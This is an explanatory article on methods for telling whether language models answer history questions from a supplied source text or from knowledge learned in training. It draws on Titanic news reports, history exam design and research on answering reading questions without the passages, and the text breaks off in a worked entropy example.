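# Source Text or Prior Knowledge: How Tests Show What Language Models Use to Answer History Questions

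## Why a correct answer does not show where it came from

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a history question using what they learned from training on enormous quantities of text or using a document the user supplies with the question. Both often lead to the same answer, so a correct answer alone does not show which one the model used. Researchers have built a range of tests to find out. In most of them, the tester removes the document, replaces it with an invented one, changes a fact in it or cuts the line that contains the answer, and then checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

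The source text is the document or passage supplied with a question. Prior knowledge is whatever the model learned in training and can state without the source text. Research papers usually call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines it this way. A source-grounded question is one written so that a model needs the source text to answer it, but a tester has to check whether the model really does need it.

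### Two routes to the same answer

In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of existing text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters each time to make the word that actually followed more likely. The model learns facts as a by-product. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the example of a model that receives "The capital of Hungary is" and will probably continue with "Budapest". Similarly, a model trained on enough sentences about the *Titanic* will probably give 1912 as the year it sank. The training process does not label a fact with the name of the document it came from.

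Models are more likely to recall facts that are repeated often in their training text. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the training text and tracked how likely the model was to reproduce them. Each exposure produced a small gain, which faded unless the fact was repeated. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that how often a fact occurs in the training data of a model called OLMo strongly predicts how reliably the model recalls it. Frequency predicts recall of any single fact less well. In *LMEnt* (2025), models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch of training and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. An event's fame is therefore only a rough guide to whether a given model has learned a given detail about it.

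The source text, the user's instruction and the question reach the model as one stretch of text, the prompt. The parameters stay fixed while the model produces its answer. Every word of that answer depends on both the prompt and the parameters, since even a model that copies a figure from the source text needs its training to handle the English. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call this combination an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour". Saying that an answer came from the source text therefore means that a different source text would have produced a different answer.

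Looking inside the model has not settled where its answers come from. Augenstein's group compared methods that trace an answer to particular training examples with methods that trace it to particular neurons, and the two gave different explanations. Such methods also take a lot of computation and require full access to the parameters, which the makers of the best-known chatbots do not publish. So most testers ask the model questions and study its answers.

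When a source text is accurate, a correct answer does not show whether the model used the text or its training. The *United States Senate Inquiry*, the report of a Senate committee that investigated the loss of the *Titanic* in 1912, gives the number of people saved as 706. Suppose a tester supplies that report, asks how many people survived, and gets the answer 706. The model may have found the number in the report, or it may have produced it from training and might have given the same answer if the tester had supplied an unrelated document.

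In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) collected 50 easy factual questions that ChatGPT could already answer unaided, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. They paired each question with a single sentence containing the answer. All the models they tried, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, scored perfectly or nearly so. The researchers drew no conclusions about comprehension from those scores, because a model that ignored the supplied sentences could have scored just as well.

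### A newspaper that was wrong

The newspapers of Monday 15 April 1912 are more useful to a tester, because many of them were wrong. The New York *Evening Sun* ran the headline "All saved from Titanic after collision", one of several headlines quoted in Molly Brown House Museum's *EXTRA! EXTRA!*. According to the transcription in Click Americana's *RMS Titanic news*, Baltimore's *Evening Sun* reported that the liners *Parisian* and *Carpathia* had taken on the passengers, that the *Virginian* was towing the ship into Halifax, and that "no lives have been lost on the damaged vessel".

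By then the *Titanic* had been on the seabed for hours. The Senate committee put the sinking at 12.47 that morning, New York time, and counted 2,223 people aboard and 1,517 dead. GG Archives' *American Inquiry and Titanic Investigation* reproduces these figures. The British inquiry counted 1,490 dead, and later researchers have put the toll close to 1,500.

With the Baltimore report as the source text, the correct answer depends on whether the question is about the report or the event. The correct answer to "According to this report, how many people died?" is none, but the correct answer to "How many people died?" is about 1,500.

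The two questions call for different standards. An answer is faithful if it gives what is in the source text, whether or not that is true, and factually accurate if it is true, whatever the source text contains. For the Baltimore report, "nobody died" is faithful but false, while "about 1,500" is true but unfaithful. This distinction is established. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) separates consistency with world knowledge from alignment with a specific source in much the same way, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks for language models, scores answers grounded in a supplied document separately from answers drawn from the model's own knowledge.

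The standards of faithfulness and accuracy can also give different results when an answer adds something to the source text. The source may imply a claim in the answer, contradict it, or leave it open. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that none of these relations settles whether the claim is true. For example, an answer that mentions that the millionaire Benjamin Guggenheim was aboard the *Titanic* is correct. If the passage given to the model has no passenger list, a strict check for faithfulness will still count the remark as an error, while a check for accuracy will accept it.

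The tester therefore has to make clear which standard applies, and small changes in wording can have a surprisingly large effect. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 openly available models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about it, and varied only the wording of the question. For one model, Qwen3-14B, switching from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. If a tester leaves out "according to this report", the results may reflect how the question was phrased.

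### One item in five versions

A single question about the Baltimore report cannot show much about where a model's answer came from, but comparing answers across five versions can show a good deal more. The question in the table is always "According to this report, how many people died?" Here, a model "reads" if its answer follows the source text and "recalls" if its answer follows its training.

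| Version | What the model receives | A model that reads answers | A model that recalls answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source removed | The question and the name of the newspaper, no report | That it has no report to consult | About 1,500, or possibly none |
| Source intact | The report with "no lives have been lost" | None | About 1,500, or possibly none |
| Answer altered | The report with "forty lives have been lost" | Forty | About 1,500, or possibly none |
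| Ship invented | The report with made-up names for every ship and port, and no lives lost | None | A guess, since it has nothing to recall |
| Decisive sentence deleted | The report with the tow to Halifax but every statement about safety or deaths cut | That the report does not give a number | About 1,500, or possibly none |

The words "or possibly none" are there because the mistake has become famous. HuffPost wrote about the *Vancouver World*'s version, "Titanic Sinking; No Lives Lost", which a science site had called the most inaccurate headline in history. A model trained on pages like that could answer "none" without using the report, because it has learned that the papers of that day got the story wrong. If the report were obscure, asking the question with the intact source would be a clean test, because the text contradicts the truth. For a report this well known, the question also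 has to be asked with the source removed, which is called a passage-free test, to find out what the model can answer without it.

Changing the death toll in the source text to forty avoids the problem of the famous mistake, since forty is neither the real figure nor the well-known wrong one. A source text that contradicts the model's prior knowledge is called a conflict passage, and the false answer written into it is called the planted answer. A model that replies "forty" has almost certainly used the text. A reply of "1,500" is harder to interpret, because the model may not have processed the sentence, or may have processed it and still answered from prior knowledge.

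Basmov and colleagues rewrote their 50 sentences to contradict known facts, for example by saying that Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. GPT-3.5 fell below 70% on a measure of overlap with the right answer, and so did GPT-4 under one of two prompts. Some of the wrong answers gave the remembered fact and others were refusals, although the sentence stated the answer. They think that scores on conflict passages mix reading ability with the effect of the conflict, and that nobody can reliably separate the two afterwards.

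Success on a conflict passage can also mislead, because a model that seems to follow the prompt carefully may have no conflicting fact to recall. Some of the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested hardly ever named a book's real author when the prompt supplied a false one, but they also got none of the authors right when asked without the false statement. Here too, testers have to ask the question without the passage first, to check that the model knows the fact it is supposed to set aside.

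Those GPT results are old, and newer work finds that models have a strong tendency to follow the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models that received a contradicting document by itself followed it at least 95% of the time in nearly every condition. Augenstein's group had also found, to their surprise, that models accept a contradicting text more readily on facts that never change than on facts that change often. A death toll from 1912 doesn't change, so most current models would probably answer "forty".

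Inventing the ship removes the conflict between the text and the model's prior knowledge. Basmov and colleagues did the equivalent by replacing Wollstonecraft with a people called the Zogloxians, about whom no model could have learned anything, and scores returned to nearly perfect, just below those for the true sentences. The tester also has to change the other identifying details, because a huge new liner, an iceberg and a rescue by the *Carpathia* still identify the event when only the word *Titanic* is replaced. An invented document cannot test whether a model will resist its own prior knowledge, because the model has no prior knowledge of the invented subject.

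When the decisive sentence is removed, the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. This version catches models that fill the gap from memory and models that guess. However, the remaining text may still suggest an answer. If it reports passengers moving to other ships in a calm sea, a reader could make the reasonable, if weak, inference that nobody drowned. The wording of the abstention matters too. Basmov and colleagues told their models to return the word "None" when a text held no answer, but that would be ambiguous here because "none" could also be the death toll.

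### Why history makes it harder

It is hard to tell where a correct answer came from partly because famous historical sources are transcribed, quoted and explained many times on the open web, where developers gather most of their training text. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions, answers or passages are in the training data. Augenstein reports high levels of contamination in the standard benchmarks, and sharp drops in performance when the questions are slightly reworded. Even a newly written history question can be contaminated if it rests on a well-known document, because the training data may include the passage together with a historian's explanation of it.

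Real sources are also wrong more often than the passages in most reading tests, and wrong in complicated ways. Readers can follow the *Titanic* error from office to office in the testimony collected in the U.S. Senate's *"Titanic" Disaster* (1912). Maurice Farrell, an editor at the news agency Dow, Jones & Co., read out his wire for the morning of 15 April, which at 8.35 carried a statement from officers of the White Star Line, the ship's owner, that there was no danger of loss of life. At another session the chairman read out a telegram of the same date, signed White Star Line, that ended "All safe". The *Carpathia*'s wireless operator, who was at the scene, swore that he had sent nothing anyone could take that way. Most of the doubt was gone by the next day, according to the Library of Virginia's *Headlines*, but the surviving papers of the 15th still contain what their editors believed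 that afternoon.

Many sources also hedge. The Chicago Daily News' *Liner Parisian Assists in Task* (1912) called it "probable" that all the passengers were safe and reported that the ship was heading for Halifax under her own steam. A few lines later, it gave the operator's last message, that she was apparently doomed. The article mentions no deaths, but "none" would be a careless answer to a question about how many it reported. The models in Basmov and colleagues' study did worst on hedged sentences. GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral kept to the text fairly well when it made plain statements. When it described what could have been true or was unlikely, they often answered as if the text had settled the matter, and prior knowledge again influenced their answers.

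The remaining difficulty is that historians are supposed to bring outside knowledge to a document. In Farrell's wire, the *Titanic* calls "C. Q. D.", which means nothing to a reader who does not know that it was a distress signal. A good answer about how far to trust the Baltimore report notes that the ship had sunk long before an evening paper went to press, that the news had come second-hand by wireless, and that the company had reasons to be reassuring. Hardly any of that is in the text. A model that used only the source text would be a poor historian, because it would have to accept the tow to Halifax.

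Knowing that about 1,500 people died interferes with answering "According to this report, how many died?" but is essential for answering "Is this report reliable?" Examiners sometimes test both skills, as in a Polish school exam question that tells candidates to use the sources and their own knowledge.

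## History exams for students: how source questions are written and what they measure

A student who correctly answers a question about a document may have understood the document, remembered an earlier lesson or guessed. School examiners faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model, but they have the advantage of being able to ask students to talk through a question as they answer it. Researchers who tried this found that students often made little use of the source they were given.

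### Writing the question

The Advanced Placement (AP) programme offers college-level courses to American high school students, and many colleges give credit for good scores on its exams. In the 2010s the College Board, which runs the programme, redesigned its US history exam so that every multiple-choice question refers to a source. Lawrence Charap describes the rules for writing these questions in a chapter of Ercikan and Seixas's *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking* (2015). The question writer first chooses a short excerpt, cartoon, map or chart. Students need not have seen it before, but it has to relate to something in the course.

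Next the writer decides which skill to test. The New York State Education Department's *Task Models for Stimulus Based Multiple-Choice Question* is a draft list of 18 templates for doing this. Each states what students receive and what they must do with it, such as choosing a claim that follows from the evidence or identifying a central cause of an event. Some templates require outside knowledge. In one, students work out a source's purpose, bias or intended audience "using background knowledge". In another, they look in the source for support for a claim, and the question must rely on their knowledge "rather than on straight comprehension of text".

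Test designers call the wrong options distracters. Good distracters belong to the right period, so that a vague sense of the topic is not enough to pick the correct answer. Reich's chapter in *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking* gives an example from a New York exam, which asked for a major result of the Nuremberg trials. The correct option was that Nazi leaders had to answer for their actions. The distracters were the division of Germany into four zones, the founding of the United Nations and the creation of NATO, all real events of the 1940s that the class had probably covered. One student chose the four zones after remarking that Nuremberg sounded like Germany. Sam Wineburg, an educational psychologist and long-standing critic of these tests, wrote for History News Network that multiple-choice items "work by tricking test-takers".

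Finally, students try out the questions. The College Board asked some students to think aloud, saying whatever came to mind as they worked. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Cognitive Interviews and Tryouts Protocols* (2017) describes a similar procedure for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what students know. Charap quotes one AP student who said the new format "requires a lot of thinking". The comment is encouraging but does not show what the student was thinking about.

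The AP rules forbid questions that only check whether students understood the passage, because someone who had never studied American history could answer them. Question writers also try to avoid asking for facts unconnected to the passage. They want students to combine reading and knowledge, which is reasonable in a history exam but makes it hard to tell which of the two produced an answer.

Getting students to combine sources with prior knowledge is hard. The AP exam also has an essay question based on a set of documents, originally 15 to 20. Reisman, in *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking*, writes that the exam's committee noticed students could write the whole essay from the documents and rarely added anything they had learned in class. The committee cut the set to about half a dozen to force students to use outside knowledge, but few students did so in 1982, the first year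 of the shorter version.

### A released question

Charap's chapter includes two sample questions on a paragraph from *Grand Expectations*, a 1996 book by the historian James Patterson. Patterson begins by calling economic growth the most decisive force shaping American attitudes after the Second World War. He writes that prosperity grew gradually in the late 1940s, faster in the 1950s and enormously in the 1960s, by which time the boom astonished observers. He ends by quoting an economist and the former British prime minister Edward Heath, who both thought it the greatest in history.

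The first question asks for a significant result of this trend. The options are:

- (A) the sexual revolution
- (B) a fall in the number of immigrants seeking entry
- (C) the rise of the Sun Belt, the southern and south-western states, as a political and economic force
- (D) a fall in the number of women in the workforce

The answer is C, but the paragraph gives no evidence for it. A student has to know that people and industry moved south and west after the war. To rule out B and D, the student must also know that immigration and women's employment both rose. The sexual revolution is the best distracter, since it did happen in the 1960s and affluence arguably contributed to it.

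The second question asks which aspect of the trend many federal policies of the 1960s addressed. The correct answer is that pockets of poverty persisted despite overall affluence, and a student who remembers President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty can choose it immediately. The other options are that affluence had effectively eliminated racial discrimination, that rising living standards encouraged industrial workers to join unions, and that private industry boomed although federal spending was growing more slowly. Patterson's paragraph does not cover poverty, race, unions or federal spending. It only identifies the trend, which a student could also infer from the options, since two of them contain the word "affluence".

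These are fair history questions, but they are poor tests of whether someone can use a source. A careful reader who knew nothing about postwar America could not answer them from the excerpt alone, and a well-prepared student would hardly need the excerpt. A language model has usually been trained on far more text about postwar America than any student has read.

### How historians read

Critics often judge exam questions like these against three reading skills that Wineburg identified by watching historians work and defines in *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (1998). Sourcing means judging a document's value as evidence by considering where it came from, including who wrote it, when and why. Corroboration means comparing a document's details with other documents before accepting them as fact. Contextualization means placing events in their time and surroundings.

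For example, a reader would corroborate the Baltimore newspaper's report on the *Titanic* by checking it against the Senate inquiry. A reader can do much of the sourcing and corroboration with the documents supplied, but contextualization depends more on prior knowledge.

The skills come from Wineburg's study *Historical Problem Solving* (1991). Eight historians and eight strong high school seniors thought aloud while reading eight documents about the fighting at Lexington, Massachusetts, which began the American Revolutionary War in April 1775. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel by Howard Fast.

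Wineburg summarised the results for the American Historical Association (1992). The historians usually looked first at who had written a document, while most students read from the first word to the last. When he asked everyone to rank the documents by trustworthiness, the average correlation was 0.65 among the historians' rankings and 0.14 among the students', where 1 would be perfect agreement. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, but three students ranked it at or near the top. One historian remembered a detail about the colonists' battle formation, went back to find its source, saw that it came from the novel and dismissed the detail with a laugh.

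Four of the historians did not specialise in American history and averaged only 35% on a short quiz about the period, but they read the documents much as the specialists did. Wineburg's *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991) describes how one of them, a medievalist, responded to a letter that the colonial leader Joseph Warren sent to London after the battle. The medievalist saw that Warren was professing loyalty to the king while blaming the king's government.

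Of the eight students, Darrel knew the most history in the conventional sense, but he found the same letter confusing. He correctly remembered that the colonies would declare independence the following year, and this led him to misread the letter. He assumed that the colonies had wanted independence all along and that Warren's loyalty was a pretence. A model that answers from prior knowledge can make the same kind of mistake.

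Good readers still need background knowledge. Reisman points out that even the medievalist must have known the basic story of the American Revolution. She also cites a study by Carla van Boxtel and Jannet van Drie in which knowing the key historical concepts was the best predictor of how well students could place images and documents in context.

Wineburg's 1998 study shows more closely what prior knowledge contributes. Two historians thought aloud as they read seven documents about Abraham Lincoln, slavery and race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War, while the other taught American history but had a different specialty. The Lincoln scholar set out the main issues within four minutes, while the other historian took 43. Wineburg counted 7 times when the Lincoln scholar admitted confusion, asked a question or identified a gap in his knowledge, and 21 for the other historian.

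The non-specialist made up for this by rereading. He referred back to earlier documents 20 times, compared with 3 for the specialist. He made nine of those references while reading a text by John Bell Robinson, who argued that God had ordained slavery. He compared Robinson, Lincoln and Lincoln's opponent Stephen Douglas, and worked out that Lincoln based his case against slavery on natural rights and the Declaration of Independence, and used God only to stress people's shared humanity. By the end he had reached an interpretation similar to the one the specialist started with.

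The study had only two readers, so it cannot show how historians in general behave. But if Wineburg had collected only the final interpretations, he would have had trouble telling which man already had his before reading the documents and which had built his from them.

### What students do with the questions

For *Cognitive Validity* (2017), Mark Smith had 27 accomplished students think aloud while answering multiple-choice items from NAEP's grade 12 US history exam. He wanted to check whether the items drew out the "historical analysis and interpretation" they were supposed to measure. According to the summary in his dissertation, *Assessments of historical thinking* (2014), students instead recalled or recognised facts, relied on ordinary reading comprehension or used test-taking strategies.

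One item showed Depression-era houses in a cloud of dust and asked which famous book was about conditions like these. The options were *The Great Gatsby*, *The Scarlet Letter*, *The Grapes of Wrath* and *For Whom the Bell Tolls*. A student called Julia correctly chose *The Grapes of Wrath* because it had come up in history class. She had read none of the four books and called the item "almost a rote memory question". Smith and Joel Breakstone report in Ercikan and Seixas that none of the 27 students used the intended skills on this item. They also saw students get NAEP items right by matching a word in the question to a word in one of the options.

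Reich had already found something similar on New York's exams. For *Testing Historical Knowledge* (2009), he asked 13 tenth-graders to think aloud. In his later chapter, he reports that they answered 15 questions each and that he could tell whether they knew the tested fact in 185 of the 195 cases. The students chose the right answer without knowing the fact 32 times, nearly a third of all their right answers, and chose a wrong answer despite knowing the fact 16 times.

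Some students guessed correctly by using clues in the test. One question asked which of four quotations was the clearest example of appeasement. A student called Roman didn't know the word, but thought it sounded like "pleasing" and correctly picked the speaker who praised the 1938 Munich Pact for saving Europe. Another student, Lawrence, had to say which of four events came first and led to the others. He guessed the Treaty of Versailles. Two questions later he read that the treaty had punished Germany for its part in the First World War, and he changed his answer to the war. Reich calls this skill test-wiseness. He found that the questions drew on it, along with knowledge of the course and literacy, but not on the disciplinary thinking that the state's standards called for.

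Multiple-choice questions designed to measure historical thinking do so somewhat better. In Smith's dissertation, twelve high school students thought aloud while answering items from the Historical Thinking Test, which is designed to measure sourcing, corroboration and contextualization. The dissertation reports that these items prompted students to use the intended skills more often than items from existing standardised tests did, but also prompted irrelevant reasoning.

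Smith and Breakstone had more success with short written tasks called History Assessments of Thinking. One shows a 1932 painting of the first Thanksgiving, with the date in the caption. Students have to say whether it helps historians understand relations between the Wampanoag and the Pilgrim settlers in 1621, and briefly explain why. The best answers point out that it was painted 311 years later. In an early trial, one student instead rejected the painting because, he wrote, the two peoples had met with violence and hatred and never held such a "party". If the task had asked only for "agree" or "disagree", he would have got full marks using only prior knowledge. His written explanation showed that he had ignored the date.

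Smith, Breakstone and Wineburg (2018), in *History Assessments of Thinking*, compared eight of these tasks with multiple-choice versions by asking 26 students to think aloud as they worked. Students used historical thinking in both formats. The written versions better showed how skilled they were at it, and the multiple-choice versions led to more irrelevant reasoning.

A task can require a written explanation without being source-grounded. In another of the tasks, students read two letters from the archives of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and decide which is older. The designers have removed the dates. One letter is about lynching and the other is about the abuse of Black children in a previously all-white school. To answer, students need to know that lynching had become rare by the time of school desegregation in the 1950s. The Thanksgiving task has the opposite weakness.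 Stephen Klein, an AP consultant, complained in 1983 that students could often judge reliability by a "pat formula", such as trusting eyewitnesses over hearsay. A well-drilled student could likewise write that late sources are unreliable without thinking much about the one in the Thanksgiving task, although she would still have to read the caption.

### Rewriting the dust-storm question

The NAEP question about the dust storm can become one that needs its source. The photograph has to go, because students only had to recognise which book matched it. An invented letter can replace it:

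> Cimarron County, Oklahoma, 12 May 1935. Half our road has gone to California, and Tom's brother writes from Fresno that he can get us both work. The government man paid for the cattle in March. But the county has me teaching until the end of June, so the truck stays in the barn. Ada Merrow, to her sister.

The new question is "According to the letter, why have the Merrows not left yet?" The options are:

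- (A) They are waiting for the government to pay for their cattle.
- (B) They have heard that there is no work in California.
- (C) One of them has a job to finish.
- (D) They expect the next wheat harvest to cover their debts.

| Part of the item | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A photograph of a famous disaster | A letter from an invented family | Nobody can remember what the Merrows did |
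| Question | Which book is about conditions like these? | Why has this family not left, according to the letter? | The answer is now in the source, and the wording makes clear that the letter is the standard |
| Wrong options | Novels with no connection to the dust storms | Reasons that could have kept a real family at home in 1935 | Knowing about the period no longer rules them out |
| Right option | A title that students associate with the Depression | A reason with no special link to the Depression | Knowing about the period no longer points to it |

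The wrong options also share more words with the letter than the right one does. "Government", "cattle", "work" and "California" all appear in A or B, so a student who matches words will probably choose a wrong answer. The letter rules out both options, and it contains nothing about wheat or debts. The writer should still try the question on people who have not seen the letter. If many more than a quarter of them choose C, the wording is giving away the answer.

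The College Board would probably reject the new question, because someone who had never studied the Depression could answer it. Ercikan and colleagues saw the same problem when 35 Canadian students thought aloud on 11 tasks about the First World War. One task asked whom a group of newspaper editors blamed in a letter. Only 32% of the students showed any historical thinking on it, the lowest share for any task, because they could answer by understanding the excerpt alone. Such questions measure historical thinking poorly, but they are useful for testing whether a model has used a text.

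A second, written question could restore some of the historical reasoning by asking students whether Ada's letter is good evidence that the Merrows eventually moved to California. A good answer would point out that in May 1935 she could only describe their plans, and that a historian would want a later record, such as an address in Fresno. Students would need to use sourcing and corroboration, and they would still depend on the letter.

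### Why a model's explanation is weaker evidence

Even with students, a think-aloud gives an incomplete picture. Ercikan and colleagues warn that people differ in how aware they are of their thinking and in how willing and able they are to describe it. Their own coders sometimes disagreed about what a remark showed. But students make these remarks while choosing an answer, and an interviewer can follow them up. When the researchers asked Julia afterwards whether she had read *The Grapes of Wrath*, she said no, which fitted her account that she had recognised the title from class.

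A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which may look much like a student's think-aloud. However, the model produces that reasoning in the same way as the answer. On the AP question, it could write that Patterson describes a postwar boom and that the boom led to the rise of the Sun Belt. Both steps would be true, and the explanation would refer to the excerpt, but the model might have chosen the Sun Belt without it. To find out, a tester has to remove the excerpt and ask the question again.

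## Removing the passage: how much can be answered without it

The passage-free test is older than language models. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, ran two experiments in which 197 college students answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, without the passages. Each question had five options, and the students scored well above the roughly 20% expected from random guessing.

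Without the passages, students with higher SAT verbal scores still did better, and the questions that were hard for ordinary test-takers tended to be hard for these students too. If the questions had depended on the passages, removing them should have reduced everyone to guessing, and the differences between strong and weak students should have mostly disappeared. Katz and colleagues concluded that the scores depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

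### How the students did it

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT for the College Board, investigated the students' methods while preparing a revised test for 1994. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave sets of the new questions without passages to students with strong verbal skills at eight secondary schools. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that the researchers compared the results of these 350 high school juniors with those of 10,000 students who had taken the new test with its passages. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the students who had read the passages.

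The two groups differed by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. If that was the largest gap, as Viadero's wording suggests, the passages helped less than one might expect. But the comparison may understate how much the passages helped, because the students without them were unusually good at this kind of test.

Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire about their strategies. The two most common were choosing answers that fitted the other questions and working out the main theme of the missing passage from all the questions and options. These also worked better than the others.

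A more recent SAT set, on a story about a teacher called Miss Spivey, shows how this can work. In one question, students must choose whether a place called Threestep is a summer retreat, a small rural town, the home of a prominent university or a comfortable suburb. Other questions in the set mention Miss Spivey's students, a train station, the Georgia heat and the WPA, a federal jobs agency of the 1930s. A student who reads all the questions will probably imagine a teacher arriving in the rural South during the Depression and correctly choose the small rural town.

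Two ETS researchers, Freedle and Kostin (1996), defended the SAT in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*. They showed that students guessed a larger share of the answers correctly when they saw more questions about the same missing passage, because the extra questions acted as a rough substitute for the text. They also argued that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, which would explain why scores with and without it rise and fall together. Katz's group had treated that correlation as their most important evidence against the test in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply to an earlier commentary by Freedle and Kostin. Freedle and Kostin concluded that the test was probably valid.

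Part of the disagreement is about what the SAT is for. A college may not mind whether applicants show their verbal ability by reading a passage or by reconstructing one. But the defence does not help to establish where an answer came from, because its supporters accept that students answered many of the questions without the passage. The revised test had the same problem. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* describes a trial of two forms of the revised test, with and without passages, in which more than 60% of the questions were flawed.

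Freedle and Kostin's result gives anyone testing a model a reason to ask the questions one at a time, so that the model cannot piece the passage together from the other questions.

### Models that had only the question

By 2018 researchers had published hundreds of papers on machine reading comprehension, but many did not report how well a model could do if it ignored the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the missing checks on five popular benchmarks. They trained models on the normal data, on questions with random words in place of their passages, and on passages paired with random questions. Where a model had to choose its answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers among the random words.

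In the Children's Book Test, a model is given 20 sentences from a story and must supply the word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one model got 55.7% right from the incomplete sentence alone and 52.5% with the story. Results for prepositions were similar. The model presumably got most of these answers from grammar and common phrases. In one task from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories generated from templates, accuracy was 91% with the question alone and 93% with the story included.

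Two of the benchmarks used news articles. In Who-did-What, the model has to fill in a person's missing name. It got 67.0% right with the article and question, and 41.8% with only the question. The designers of the CNN benchmark had replaced all the names with placeholders, and there the same type of model fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the article. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the models trained on Who-did-What had memorised facts about particular people, and thought this justified hiding the names.

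SQuAD, in which a model answers by copying a phrase from a paragraph, held up best of the benchmarks. Removing the paragraph cut the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, from 79.1 to 4.0. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every new benchmark come with question-only and passage-only scores. They worried that researchers had little reason to publish these scores, since an unflattering result could hurt a paper's chances of acceptance.

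The 2018 models had learned mainly from each benchmark's training questions, so they could use patterns in how people had written those questions. Modern language models also have knowledge learned from ordinary text. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives passage-free scores for four OLMo models. They answered only 2% to 6% of the original SQuAD questions correctly, but between 36% and 61% of those in BoolQ. The BoolQ scores don't show much knowledge, because the questions have yes-or-no answers and random guessing would get about half of them right.

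SQuAD 2.0 scores are even more misleading. Without the paragraphs, the same models scored 52% to 56%, roughly ten times or more their scores on the original version. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph does not answer, for which the correct response is "unanswerable". The prompt allowed that response, which is sensible for almost any question about a missing paragraph, so much of the score probably came from the models declining to answer.

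### The SAT again, with GPT-4

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) repeated the SAT experiment on language models using *AGIEval*, a collection of exams written for people. They ran its 206 SAT English questions with and without the passages. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model and method | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-003, question only | 74.8% | 38.4% |
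| ChatGPT, question only | 81.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4, question only | 88.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, after five solved examples | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4, explaining before answering | 85.9% | 25.2% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Models that did better with the passages also did better without them, as Katz had found with students. GPT-4's best score without the passages was close to the 66% that Zhong and colleagues give as average human performance with them, although they estimated that figure from overall SAT scores, not from these questions.

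Correcting for guessing gives a rough estimate of how many answers GPT-4 knew. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 51.0% gives a *k* of about 35%, and 63.6% gives about 51%. These figures probably overstate what GPT-4 knew, because a model can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

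The last two rows show how much the method matters. Five solved examples made no difference when GPT-4 had the passages but added more than 12 points when it didn't. Asking for an explanation first cut the score without the passages to chance, probably because GPT-4 used the explanation to point out that the passage was missing and then didn't choose an option. When the examples included worked explanations, its score rose back to 62.6%. A tester who only asked for an explanation first could have concluded that the questions were impossible without their passages. It is safer to tell the model to choose an option even if information is missing.

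Some of these SAT questions are about history. One pair of passages comes from speeches on American expansion by Albert Beveridge and William Jennings Bryan, and a question asks how the two men differed over American liberty. In the correct option, Beveridge thinks liberty in the United States is exemplary enough to justify conquering other places, and Bryan warns that an empire would undermine it. Anyone who knows that Beveridge was a leading imperialist and that Bryan opposed imperialism in his 1900 presidential campaign can choose this option without reading either speech.

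### Scoring each question separately

*World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) presents two measures that show which questions need their passages, which a benchmark's average does not show. The researchers trained two versions of ELECTRA, a small language model, on RACE++, a large set of English reading exams for students in China. One version received the passage, the question and four options, and got 85.0% right. The other never saw a passage and still got 57.3% right.

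One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Without the passage, a model can rule out David but has little reason to prefer any of the other three.

The first measure, the effective number of options, extends this idea to cases where the model finds some options more likely than others. It uses the probability *p* that the model gives to each option. The entropy *H*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, is

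*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and the effective number of options is *N* = 2^*H*. If all four options are equally likely, *H* is 2 bits and *N* is 4. If the model is certain, *H* is 0 and *N* is 1.

The second measure is the information gained from the passage, which is *H* without the passage minus *H* with it. Liusie and colleagues call it an approximation of mutual information.

The correct answer is C for both the AP question about the postwar boom and the question about Ada Merrow's invented letter. The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic.

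| Question | Probabilities for A, B, C, D | *H* | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postwar boom, no excerpt | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.85 bits | 1.8 |
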